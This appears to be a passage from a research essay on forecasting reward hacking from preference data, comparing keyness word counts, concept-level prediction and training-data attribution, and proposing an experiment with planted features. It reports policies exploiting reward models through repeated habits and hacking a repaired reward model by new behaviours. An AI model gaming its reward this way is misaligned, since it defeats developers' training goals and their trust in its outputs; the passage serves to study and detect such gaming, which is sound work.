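The Dynalize method looks for habits that the reward seems to encourage during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and can propose a penalty for such a habit. Another model checks each new response against the current list of penalties, and each one that applies reduces the reward by 0.5. With these penalties, the counselling score ended at 3.84. The story score ended at 60.8 with them and 56.0 without them.

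Baldo and colleagues don't report how often "Okay" or *galactic* appears in the chosen and rejected responses, so it is unclear whether a keyness table would have revealed either problem in advance. The story preferences are public, and anyone could count *galactic* in them. But the preference data might not show either problem. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless, as is a single story about a galactic empire. The problem is repetition across responses, and an annotator compares only two responses at a time.

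Keyness should be much better at detecting the habit once it starts to spread. If the policy's latest responses are the target corpus and its responses from before training are the reference, *galactic* would soon be near the top of the list. This comparison needs no labels and takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. It would not detect a habit that has no fixed vocabulary, and a language model that reads the responses is the better choice for those cases.

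Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the counselling reward model using their findings. To the original set of roughly 30,000 pairs, they added about 15,000 in which the chosen response triggered none of the known penalties and the rejected one triggered at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate on test pairs as the old one (78.6% versus 78.5%). The policy also hacked the new model, mostly through different behaviours.

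This result suggests that even a correct list of current exploits won't predict future ones. It is less clear whether better preference data would have helped. The chosen response in each new pair also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new pairs may have reinforced flaws that the list did not cover. New judgements from psychologists would have tested this better.

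Labels may also carry information that no reader would notice in the responses. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes preference training that changes which animal a model picks as its favourite. The effects of DPO were strongest for cats and lions. If neither response in a pair mentions animals, a word count is unlikely to find the cause.

### The approaches compared

The table compares keyness with the two model-based approaches.

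| | Keyness | Concept-level prediction | Training-data attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The text of the pairs and their labels | The pairs and a model's activations, often with an autoencoder | Usually a trained model, and examples of the behaviour |
| Cost | Usually minutes on an ordinary computer | One pass of every response through a model, plus any autoencoder training | From about $30 for activation scores on 378,000 pairs to hours of gradient calculations |
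| Can name | Words, phrases, formatting and written rules | Topics, tones and habits with no fixed wording | The pairs responsible, but not what they have in common |
| Misses | Meaning without fixed wording, leakage, timing | Concepts the model or autoencoder represents poorly, timing | Behaviours nobody has noticed, causes spread over many pairs |
| Evidence that it predicts behaviour | None direct, only the theory of Moya and colleagues | R² of 0.9 for Goodfire and a correlation of 0.741 for Sun and colleagues | Removing 8% of pairs reduced one behaviour by 63% for Goodfire, but removal failed for others |

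Unlike the other approaches, attribution usually begins after training. It can still support a forecast if a developer trains a small model first and assumes that a larger one will learn from the same pairs. Some evidence supports this assumption. *Patterning in Practice* calculated weights from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, and the same weights also reduced style bias in the versions with 2 and 27 billion. They worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B.

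Concept-level methods have the best evidence so far, because researchers have compared their forecasts with what training did. But neither of their results in the table measures reward hacking. Both cover all the changes the researchers tracked, including those the developers wanted, and both concern DPO rather than a policy optimized against a separate reward model. *From Data to Behavior* proposes a similar forecast, which averages a model's internal representations of the training data, adds the result to the model's activations and looks for biases in the output. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* notes that fewer studies forecast behaviour than forecast how well a model will learn a dataset.

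No published study appears to have compared all three approaches on the same preference data or tested concept-level forecasts against a keyness baseline. Ravuru and Srivastava compared a word statistic with a language model's rules, but they studied classifiers of toxic comments, not models trained on preferences.

*Patterning in Practice* comes closest to a direct comparison, because it checked its weights for individual pairs against simple surface features. The strongest correlation was with the difference in word count, at −0.228, so length accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. Bullet points had a correlation of −0.073, which disappeared among pairs of similar length. The attribution method was therefore using information that these counts did not capture. However, the experiment tested repairing a reward model, and the comparison did not include a ranked list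 of words.

For a feature with fixed wording, keyness would probably predict the effect of DPO about as well as a concept-level method. Goodfire's forecast is based on discordant counts, so an internal feature that responds to the phrase *Great question* should have nearly the same count as the phrase. Concept-level prediction should be better for features that can be worded in many ways, such as accepting a false premise. Even then, the preference pairs may indicate the wrong direction of change, as they did for sycophancy in Blank and colleagues' experiment.

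### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to plant features of known strength in a preference dataset, use each method to predict reward hacking, and then train the policy to check the predictions. Goodfire's experiment with planted goblins tested a repair rather than a prediction.

The test could start from 100,000 pairs in which the same model wrote both responses, so that differences between models can't explain the labels. One team would plant 24 features, each in a separate set of 2,500 pairs that don't already contain it. Twelve would be lexical, such as a stock opening, an unusual adjective or a semicolon in the first sentence. The other twelve would be semantic, such as an everyday analogy or an unsupported claim of expert agreement, worded differently each time. A classifier that uses only words and short phrases should not be able to detect the semantic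 features in new responses.

For each feature, the team would add it to the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in the others, without changing any labels. Three lexical and three semantic features would have each of these strengths:

| Share of pairs won | Discordant counts | McNemar's statistic | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,250 and 1,250 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1,375 and 1,125 | 25 | 0.20 |
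| 60% | 1,500 and 1,000 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 1,750 and 750 | 400 | 0.85 |

These strengths are realistic, since *Patterning in Practice* reports that the longer response wins 56 to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. The weakest real effect in the table would only just pass the threshold of 23.9 for 50,000 candidate words, so it would also test how much sensitivity keyness loses by considering so many.

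Four more features would test leakage. Each would win exactly half of its pairs but accompany large differences in accuracy, as tables did in the earlier example. Plain keyness should miss all four, while a regression that includes accuracy should find them.

To limit the side effects of editing, the team should have the same model rewrite both responses in every pair, adding the feature to only one. The starting policy should also produce each feature in perhaps 2 to 10% of its responses, so that training can amplify it.

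A separate team that doesn't know the features would then apply the methods and submit a ranked list for each, with a direction and a predicted size for every entry. Attribution would use a small reward model trained on a tenth of the pairs, along with examples of the planted features and an equal number of decoys. Because this gives attribution a considerable advantage, its results should count only towards predicting size and direction, not discovery.

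The researchers would next train policies with DPO and with reinforcement learning against a reward model, using at least two starting models and several random seeds. As a control, they would train the same models on data without planted features. They would measure how much the log odds of each feature changed on new prompts, and test the reward model separately with edited pairs. If a forecast failed, the separate test would show whether the labels had failed to predict the reward or the reward had failed to predict the behaviour. Saving the policy at regular intervals would show when each feature began to spread.

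The main results would be the share of planted features in each method's top 50 and the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes, calculated separately for lexical and semantic features. If keyness matched the concept-level forecast on lexical features, there would be little reason to run a model-based search for them. If the concept-level forecast did better even on lexical features, what the starting model already represents must affect learning in ways that counts can't capture. If every method did well under DPO but poorly under reinforcement learning, developers would do better to monitor the policy during training than to forecast from the pairs.
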